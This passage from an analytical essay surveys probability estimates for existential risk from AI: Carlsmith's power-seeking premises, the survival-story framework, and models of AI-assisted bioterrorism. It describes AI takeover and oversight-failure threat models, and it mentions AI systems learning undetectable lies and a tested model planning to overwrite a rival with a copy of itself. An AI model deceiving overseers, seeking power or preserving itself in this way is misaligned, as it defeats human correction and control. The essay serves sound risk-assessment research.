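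Carlsmith nevertheless gave this premise only 40%. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any physically possible conditions. But developers may need only a system that behaves well in the conditions it meets, and they can limit both those conditions and the system's abilities. Training also selects strongly against any power-seeking that developers can see. Companies have little reason to deploy a system that obviously misbehaves, so the premise requires unsafe systems that still look attractive to deploy.

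If such systems are much easier to build, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance to the fourth premise, that someone would deploy them with very costly results. Many organizations would be able to build them, some more careful than others, and the careful ones would be under pressure to keep up. But governments and companies would have strong reasons to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He gave 40% to the fifth premise, that this damage would escalate to the loss of all human power. Many competing AI systems could cause that loss without any one of them ruling the world, much as chimpanzees have little say over their future although no single human institution controls the planet.

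Carlsmith's probabilities also imply how likely the chain is to fail at each premise. In 35% of futures, APS systems are not feasible by 2070. In another 13%, they are feasible but there are no strong incentives to build them, and in another 31%, the incentives exist but safe systems are not much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. The chain fails at the fourth premise in 7% of futures, at the fifth in 8%, and at the last in only 0.3%.

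### Changes in Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith was never very confident in the 5%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He had tried to keep his numbers consistent between the versions, so the second result was not an independent check on the first.

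In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress towards APS systems cannot explain the whole change, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would be only 7.9% with the other five probabilities unchanged. He must also have raised at least one of the later probabilities, or his allowance for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit the premises.

In autumn 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He described himself as "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than what he took to be the median view at Anthropic, a comparison that cannot be converted into a probability. He also thought that writing instructions that rule out a takeover may be easy and that getting AI systems to obey any instructions is the harder problem, though he gave some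 weight to the opposite view. This bears on the third premise, because well-written rules would not make a system safe if training failed to make it follow them.

### What the conditions ask a reader to imagine

To judge how likely the second premise is, a reader assumes only that APS systems are feasible. For the third, the reader also assumes that people have strong reasons to build them. Evidence about today's AI companies and training methods bears fairly directly on both premises. For the fourth, the reader adds the assumption that unsafe but attractive systems are much easier to build than safe ones. For the fifth, the reader also assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, and must judge how well governments, companies and other AI systems would respond in a world that may differ from the present one in many other ways.

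A common mistake is to assume the earlier premises but go on picturing the present world. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to update fully on them, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are. An invented example shows how this can distort the fifth probability. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI:

| | Careful world | Careless world |
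|---|---|---|
| Probability of trillion-dollar damage | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of disempowerment, given that damage | 10% | 50% |

If the damage has already happened, the world is four times as likely to be the careless one, so the correct figure is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%, or 42%. Simply averaging the two figures in the bottom row gives 30%, which is too low. The damage is evidence that people were careless, and careless people will probably handle the next stage badly too.

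Other considerations lower the fifth probability. People in such a world would probably have much better tools for detecting and stopping dangerous AI, including other AI systems that do what their operators want. Misaligned systems might also interfere with each other. The later probabilities are the hardest to judge, partly because it is unclear how much these advantages would offset the carelessness.

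The outcome also depends on how people respond to the first failures. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for early cases in which weaker AI systems seek power and people stop them. For example, a laboratory might notice an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down. Such incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. There are precedents for such restraint. Accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have held back human cloning.

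Carlsmith doubts that warning shots would be enough. Developers might recognize a problem without being able to solve it. If they punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting when people would catch them, so warnings could become rarer even though the systems were no safer. Some organizations might continue despite the warnings, for profit or military advantage. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where emissions remain a problem although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. One anonymous reviewer of his report considered the comparison misleading, because far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than could build an APS system.

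Warning shots affect two premises. If people respond well to small incidents, they may prevent the trillion-dollar damage in the fourth premise, and if they respond only after that damage, they may still prevent the disempowerment in the fifth. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, suggested giving warning shots a separate step, which would make it easier to see whether two people disagree about the chance of a warning or about the response to it.

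### The ethical question in the last premise

The first five premises describe events that people could observe, at least in principle. The sixth also requires a judgment about what would make the future good. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. If AI systems took control and created a future of great value, humanity's loss of power would not count as an existential catastrophe.

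People might hope that humanity's disempowerment by AI would turn out well if they think intelligent systems naturally come to share the right values. Carlsmith considers that a bad reason for optimism. Other possibilities are harder to dismiss, for instance that the AI systems would have happy lives of their own or share some human values. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but that people should choose to do so knowing what it means. He gave the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe a probability of 95%, but said he had not thought about it very much.

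Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, gave it 50%. He expected the values of uncorrected AI systems to be only slightly wrong, and perhaps even better than human values. Christian Tarsney gave 80%, because humans might lose power to systems they should have empowered anyway. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for this premise with Aschenbrenner's lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.7%. The ethical disagreement matters, but it cannot explain totals that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

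### Why the reviewers reached different totals

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review the draft. Carlsmith began publishing the reviews in December 2021 and added more until 2023, including some by superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy on short-range questions). *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists twelve other reviewers and links to a public spreadsheet of their probabilities. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

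The table shows the ten reviewers whose answers fit the six premises, with Carlsmith's original numbers for comparison.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | **65%** |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | **30%** |
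| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | **12%** |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | **9%** |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | **5%** |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | **3.5%** |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | **2%** |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | **2%** |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | **0.5%** |
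| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | **0.4%** |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | **0.00002%** |

Nate Soares, who reorganized the argument, gave the highest total, more than 77%. He gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to a version of the third that assumed only the first, and 95% to an existential catastrophe after that. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity would probably fail even if alignment were only moderately difficult. He also expected few useful warnings, because he saw only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do enormous damage but people could still stop it. A second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave less than 0.001%, but may have misunderstood the last premise.

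The median of the twelve totals is about 3%, while the mean is about 17% because a few totals are very high. Neither figure represents expert opinion in general, since Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and the group was small.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected APS systems sooner than Carlsmith did, with a median date of 2030. He thought alignment would probably be difficult and had little faith in the world's response. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his stated 65%. The reviewers did not have to calculate their totals from the premises, and Kokotajlo worried that dividing a risk into many stages can make it look too small. Eli Lifland also thought the report's framing might lead readers to underestimate the risk. He argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report concentrates on avoiding catastrophe, when people should ask how the world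 could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

On the other side, Ben Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to train AI systems not to seek power, and he doubted that human evolution was a good guide to how such systems would behave. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected defenders to have good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems.

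Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's probabilities differ by a factor of five on alignment difficulty and by less on every other premise, but these moderate differences multiply to a factor of about 108 in their totals. Thorstad's total is extremely low because his figure for alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's and his figure for disempowerment is 80 times lower. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

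Reviewers who disagree widely can also reach similar totals. David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer at an AI research team, both gave 2%. Wallace's total is low mainly because he saw only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If they were feasible, his other numbers would imply a 17% chance of permanent disempowerment, about twice Carlsmith's 8%. The engineer thought APS systems were very likely and alignment difficult, but expected people to respond to early failures before those failures did great damage. News of rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's total much more than the engineer's, which depends mostly on how people respond to early failures.

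### Catastrophes outside the chain

Carlsmith's product covers only existential catastrophes that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes by 2070. It excludes those in which people use AI to do harm, such as the biological attacks in the misuse branch, and those that misaligned AI causes without seeking power.

Some catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI do not fit the premises either. An AI system too obviously unsafe to deploy might escape during testing. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Systems that do not meet the APS definition could also seek power. Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points for such cases, raising his original estimate to about 6% or 7%. He therefore describes the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. This holds only if the six probabilities are accurate, because overestimating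 some of them would inflate the product.

Lifland put the risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that introduced Carlsmith's report, warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category. A tree for all existential risk from AI would therefore need separate branches for the cases that Carlsmith's chain leaves out.

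## Counting the ways humanity survives

Carlsmith listed the steps that lead to an existential catastrophe, so any future that departs from his list counts as safe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead list the ways humanity could survive powerful AI, so any future that fits none of them counts as doom. They hope this will shift the burden of proof. A skeptic who dismisses stories of destruction as speculative also has to explain how humanity survives, and that explanation may be just as speculative.

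They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. A survival story is a future in which one of the premises is false, and the authors describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
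- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have to line up before anything can pass through. In the language of fault trees, doom sits above an AND gate with four failures below it. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of each layer in the order above, then:

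P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. The paper compares calculating it to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads.

Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed, so the analyst can ignore some questions of definition. Suppose two shipping companies might each send a boat to a castaway. The chance of rescue depends on how likely the first company is to send one, and how likely the second is to do so if the first does not. If both boats arrive, it does not matter which company gets the credit. Similarly, if research is banned but would have failed anyway, the analyst does not have to decide whether the result is a technical or a cultural plateau.

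### Why each layer might fail

A technical plateau would protect humanity only if it lasted, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would, partly because AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. AI could also be dangerous without surpassing human intelligence, since millions of human-level systems could come to run much of the economy and many weapons. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that larger language models will not learn to plan, and the worry that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. But they think these obstacles matter more to progress over decades than over millennia.

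A cultural plateau requires a ban that every major power keeps. Many decision-makers do not accept that AI threatens humanity's existence, the technology is profitable, and a country that stops developing it may fall behind its rivals. The paper suggests that an accident could overcome these obstacles, but small accidents may not persuade anyone and very large ones are less likely. It also concedes that none of its precedents, such as the end of airship development after the Hindenburg disaster, has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

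Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that useful accidents will happen, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong to stop. They think mass unemployment from rapid automation is more likely to bring about a ban. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labor unrest permanently ending automation in a field. Their nearest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Unrest in one country would also do little to stop development in another.

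Alignment in this scheme requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity, perhaps because they care only about mathematics. They need not share human values. The authors still expect conflict because companies will train AI workers to serve some people's interests against others', and AI systems will compete with people for resources and may resist human control. If a system were so indifferent to people that it left Earth, developers would go back to work on one they could use.

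Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* replies that conflict need not end in destruction, since nation-states have pursued conflicting goals for centuries without wiping out humanity. Even if power is useful for almost any goal, that does not show how much power an AI system would seek or what it would sacrifice to get it. The paper Svarc is answering also cites a list of alignment failures, and Svarc found that half the examples on it are older than the training method the paper criticizes.

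Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another because they are similarly strong, which would not be true of humanity and a vastly more powerful AI. They also cite newer tests of leading AI models, including one in which a model planned to overwrite a competing model with a copy of itself. These tests are better evidence that alignment can fail, but they do not establish how often a failure would destroy humanity.

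Small risks of oversight failing accumulate over time. A human supervisor may miss a warning, or a shutdown switch may fail. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 95% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000. AI could help make oversight more reliable, but the authors expect that new abilities will at times advance faster than the protections against them, and that developers will respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones.

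The accumulated risk depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 1.5%. The argument against oversight therefore holds only if the dangerous periods keep recurring, and it is hard to know whether they would.

### From four layers to one number

The authors calculate P(doom) for five imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

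| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | **0.01%** |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | **6.25%** |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | **21.6%** |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | **47.88%** |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | **65.61%** |

All five totals are correct. For the alignment fan, for example, the chances of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%. The formula printed below the paper's table mistakenly multiplies the chances of success, but the totals do not come from that formula.

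They miscalculate P(doom) for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of success. They put it at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's probability of destruction to the optimist's. Their probabilities of survival, 34.39% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three.

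Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping P(doom) below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. They describe this as a strong commitment, but someone who spreads their confidence over all four layers needs only moderate confidence in each. Giving each layer a 53% chance of success puts P(doom) just under 5%, and giving each 70% puts it at 0.8%. The 5% conclusion therefore depends on the challenges to the layers being serious enough to keep the chances of success to about even.

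P(doom) can depend heavily on a single disputed input. If the alignment fan accepted Svarc's objections and raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, P(doom) would fall from 21.6% to 4.3%.

The layers can also fail for the same reason. According to the paper, AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee. Suppose the alignment fan's 40% chance that oversight works were an average over all futures with powerful AI, and the chance were only 25% in those where alignment had failed. The formula requires the 25% figure, which raises P(doom) to 27%.

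Efforts to strengthen one layer may weaken another. In one example from the paper, a safety system saves a city from an AI accident in 2030, nobody then bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Suppose that better accident prevention raised the moderate optimist's figure for oversight from 50% to 60% but lowered the one for a ban from 50% to 40%. P(doom) would fall only from 6.25% to 6%.

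### What survival means here

These totals are not directly comparable with estimates for 2070 or 2100, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. The moderate optimist's 6.25% risk could fall almost entirely before 2070, or it could be spread evenly over 2,000 years, with only about 0.14 percentage points in the first 45. Shortening the horizon would also require different inputs, because a ban or a system of oversight is much more likely to last for 50 years than for 2,000.

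The definition of survival also differs. The paper counts three outcomes as doom: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. By this definition, humanity would survive if AI systems took over the world's governments but left people free to run their own lives. Carlsmith might well count the same future as permanent disempowerment.

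Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that the definition leaves out wellbeing. Competition with AI for resources could leave people alive and free but so badly off that the outcome would be comparable to extinction. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes this case. They doubt it is likely, because an AI system that took resources until people had barely enough to live on would have the same reason to take the rest.

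### Upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, praises the method but argues that it tends to overestimate the risk, because any survival story the analyst overlooks counts as doom. The usual method, which Carlsmith used, tends to underestimate the risk, because any overlooked route to destruction counts as safety. Dung therefore proposes treating the first method's result as an upper bound on the risk and the second's as a lower bound.

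Dung's example of an overlooked story is a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems. These systems keep growing more powerful, so there is no plateau. Many or even all of them are misaligned, and some may be completely outside human control. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face opposition from the others. Dung compares this with the present, in which no single person can destroy humanity and large groups that might want to would struggle to coordinate.

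Cappelen and colleagues classified such worlds as a limiting case of oversight. Dung finds this a poor fit, because people in his example do not detect or disable anything. More fundamentally, he argues that if an analyst never thought about multipolar worlds when estimating the chance that oversight succeeds, the estimate will be too low even if the definition of oversight includes them. Adding a catch-all story does not help much, since its probability would be a guess.

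The same difficulty applies to lists of catastrophes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. It first separates intended from unintended killing, then divides intended killing by whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended it. Unintended killing is the fifth category. These categories logically cover every case, but the fifth is as hard to weight as any catch-all.

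In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound and offer to add multipolar worlds as a fifth story. But the case they discuss, in which aligned AI systems hold back misaligned ones, is easier than Dung's. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a superintelligent system has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If there are many, about 30% of them are aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, humanity could survive on the share of resources that the aligned ones obtain.

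The paper lists several ways this could go wrong. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might still destroy humanity easily, and the aligned ones might be weaker. The simple model also treats each system's alignment as independent of the others'. If developers all used the same flawed training method, every system might be misaligned. That would leave Dung's original case, in which humanity depends on a balance among systems that do not care about it. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that such a balance might not protect people's autonomy.

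### How large is the gap?

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better invitation and a canceled babysitter. The estimate is technically an upper bound, since the friend might stay away for some other reason. But people know why guests miss parties, so the error should be small.

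The comparison is not very reassuring. People have seen many guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI.

The effect of an omitted story on P(doom) depends on how likely it is to succeed when the other four have failed. For the cultural plateau fan, a fifth story with a 20% chance of success in that case would lower P(doom) from 47.9% to 38.3%, and one with a 50% chance would lower it to 23.9%. The estimate would change drastically only if the omitted story were quite likely to succeed after the others had failed.

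### Danger behind a plateau

The product is an upper bound only if the success of any one layer keeps humanity safe. Vredenburgh questions this by drawing on Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually make society fragile. If the danger comes from widespread use of AI in politics, the economy and the military, it could keep growing after AI progress stopped. There might also be little warning before society reached a breaking point. Vredenburgh compares this to banks that ran down their cash reserves for years without any failure serious enough to prompt stricter rules. An AI accident might then come too late to prompt a useful ban.

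This matters most to people whose estimates depend heavily on a technical plateau. The strong optimist gives a plateau a 90% chance. If accumulative risk had even a 1% chance of destroying humanity in those futures, the optimist's total risk would rise from 0.01% to about 0.91%, roughly 90 times as large.

Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI systems capable of causing extinction over hundreds of years are powerful enough to rule out a technical plateau by definition. The formula then remains valid, but an analyst who had thought only about sudden takeovers would have to lower the probability of a plateau. They also acknowledge that a race to develop AI could cause a nuclear war before anyone built a powerful system. Such a war would need its own branch if the top event included catastrophes that AI causes indirectly.

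Misuse can cause a similar error. The paper defines a technical plateau as ruling out AI that would enable terrorists to destroy humanity, but its discussion of the later layers is mostly about systems with dangerous goals of their own. An analyst who followed that discussion might give alignment and oversight high chances of success without considering an obedient system in the hands of a terrorist, and so arrive at a P(doom) that is too low.

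### When the bounds can be trusted

Dung suggests checking whether the lower bound comes out above the upper bound. If it does, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The check works despite the different time horizons, because a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within the next few thousand years. The long-run risk must therefore be at least as high as the risk by 2070, provided that both estimates define catastrophe the same way.

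Suppose someone settles on one definition, accepts Carlsmith's 5.1% as a lower bound, and gives each of the four layers a 60% chance of success. Their upper bound is then 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, which is below their lower bound. The two sets of beliefs are therefore inconsistent, though the check does not show which is mistaken. If an optimist holds the upper bound and a pessimist holds the lower one, they disagree with each other, but neither is inconsistent.

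Bounds that do not cross can still be wrong. If the same person gave each layer a 50% chance instead, the range would run from 5.1% to 6.25%, which looks precise. Suppose, however, that a sound estimate for each layer were 35%, and that humanity would survive in 20% of the remaining futures through an omitted multipolar story. The risk would then be 0.65⁴ × 0.8, or about 14%, more than twice the supposed upper bound.

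## The biological-misuse branch and the methods of safety engineering

Carlsmith's premises, and most of the reasoning about survival stories, concern AI systems with goals of their own. In the biological-misuse branch, the AI does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user's intentions. Some steps in this branch are easier to study because researchers can give volunteers access to AI and count how many complete a laboratory task. The branch is therefore suited, up to a point, to the methods engineers developed for reactors and aircraft.

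### Three methods from engineering

In their September 2026 report, Jackson and colleagues describe three ways of adapting these methods to AI. The report draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance.

The research organization SaferAI starts its risk models from scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and colleagues sort possible attacks by attacker, target and method, then choose a few representative cases. They describe each case by how often someone starts such an attack, how likely the attacker is to complete every step, and how much harm a successful attack does. Historical data provide the values for a world without AI. Experts then use an AI system's scores on relevant tests to judge how far the system would change each value. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws many random combinations of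 values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the expected damage per year.

Barrett and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to cyberattacks. In their models, AI could change the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. AI increased the risk from every type of attack they modeled, in some cases by letting attackers do new things and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

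*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the AI system. An assessor examines the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces how each feature could lead to harm, and also works back from each harm to the features that would make it possible. This search may turn up dangers that no existing scenario covers. The resulting report card places each risk in a band and lists the assumptions behind it. A band is harder to use in a scenario tree than a probability, because the chain rule multiplies probabilities.

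A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and others propose using such a network to estimate the probability that a threat exceeds a preset limit. Exceeding the limit could trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network also includes defenses, so an analyst can estimate how much a better defense would lower that probability.

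The tables grow quickly, however. A variable with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop. If attackers and defenders respond to each other, the analyst has to extend the network, for example by adding a new set of variables for each period.

### Weaknesses the workshop identified

The developers of all three methods helped write the workshop report, so its criticisms come partly from people with a reason to defend the methods. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, according to the report. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Five inputs have 10 possible pairwise relationships and ten have 45, so modeling them all soon becomes impractical.

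An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a future AI system is equally likely to be weak or strong. With weak AI, the attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding at each step, and with strong AI, 60%. The average chance per step is 40%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 6.4% chance of completing the attack. The correct figure is the average of 0.2³ and 0.6³, which is 11.2%.

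The participants also worried about completeness. Like Carlsmith's chain, a model of a few scenarios gives only a lower bound on the total risk, which is useful for comparing safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe. Adding detail may not help where data are scarce, because a more detailed model needs more guesses and its results can look more accurate than they are. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Biology has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalog of the steps attackers take in cybersecurity.

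It may become harder to find a baseline for how often attackers succeed without AI. Reports of past attacks often do not record whether the attackers used AI, and as more people use it routinely, researchers will lose the chance to observe attacks without it. Some teams use language models as simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive, but this is circular when the task is to assess the danger of language models.

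Nobody can check a complete model against catastrophes that have not happened. The workshop report suggests checking parts of it, for example by comparing one of its inputs with the result of a randomized trial. It also suggests building several models and looking for results they share. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

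### A formula for added harm

Published models of biological misuse share a basic structure. Some number of people have the means to attempt an attack, a small share of them try, some attempts succeed, and some successful attacks start an epidemic that kills a certain number of people. AI can change any of these values. If it changes only how many people try and how often they succeed, the formula is:

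Added expected deaths per year = N × (a₁ × s₁ − a₀ × s₀) × e × D

N is the number of people with the basic means, a is the share of them who try in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, e is the chance that a successful attack starts an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic. Subscript 0 means without AI, and subscript 1 means with AI. The numbers in the table are invented.

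| Input or result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the basic means (N) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share who try each year (a) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that success starts an epidemic (e) | 10% | 10% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic (D) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Probability of an epidemic per year | 0.02% | 0.12% |
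| Expected deaths per year | **200** | **1,200** |

AI adds 1,000 expected deaths per year in this example. It would add 400 if it only raised the chance of success, and 200 if it only encouraged more people to try. The two effects together add more than 600 because the extra people who try also have the higher chance of success.

An expected 200 deaths per year is a long-run average. In almost every year nobody dies, but about once in 5,000 years a million people do.

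The analyst must estimate the chance of success for the people who would actually try, who may be more or less skilled than the average person with the means. If groups differ a lot in skill or motivation, the analyst should calculate each group's contribution separately and add the results.

The meaning of "without AI" also depends on who is asking. A government might compare the present with a world in which no one has AI, but a company deciding whether to release a model usually compares it with the models people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of the second kind, in which novices used either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it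 is weak evidence about the chance of successfully reconstructing the virus.

Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide a large total change. If ten successive releases each raised attackers' chance of success by a tenth of its previous value, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the chance would end up 2.6 times its starting value.

### From capability to risk

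Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind for "lone wolf" attacks. In these, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organization, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model has six inputs because it separates the chance of technical success in making a virus from the chance of avoiding discovery. Righetti estimated the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

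The model divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. Righetti estimates that without AI, about 20% of the biologists, 1% of the graduates and 0.1% of the others could make a virus in a laboratory. In the main AI scenario, the share rises to 11% for the graduates, and AI also helps people plan an attack. Righetti also assumes that the share of graduates who would try doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year.

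| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Probability of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, and the table gives their median answers. They had read Righetti's analysis, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. Righetti's own results are medians from a simulation, so multiplying the probability of an epidemic by the central estimate of 2.5 million deaths does not give exactly the figures in the table.

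Graduates account for most of the increase because they outnumber specialist biologists by more than 100 to 1. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI can teach people without laboratory training to do this work. The model also assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards. But it leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of biological weapon, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level.

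### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a larger survey on biological risk from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, ten times Righetti's threshold.

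| Condition | Experts' median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | **0.3%** |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | **1.5%** |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | **1.25%** |
| The same, but with two safeguards | **0.4%** |

The experts think two safeguards would together remove about 90% of the added risk, provided that both work well and that dangerous models are not available for anyone to download. One requires companies to keep the most advanced models proprietary and to protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting around a model's safety rules. The other is a law that makes suppliers of synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders.

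The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched them by April 2025.

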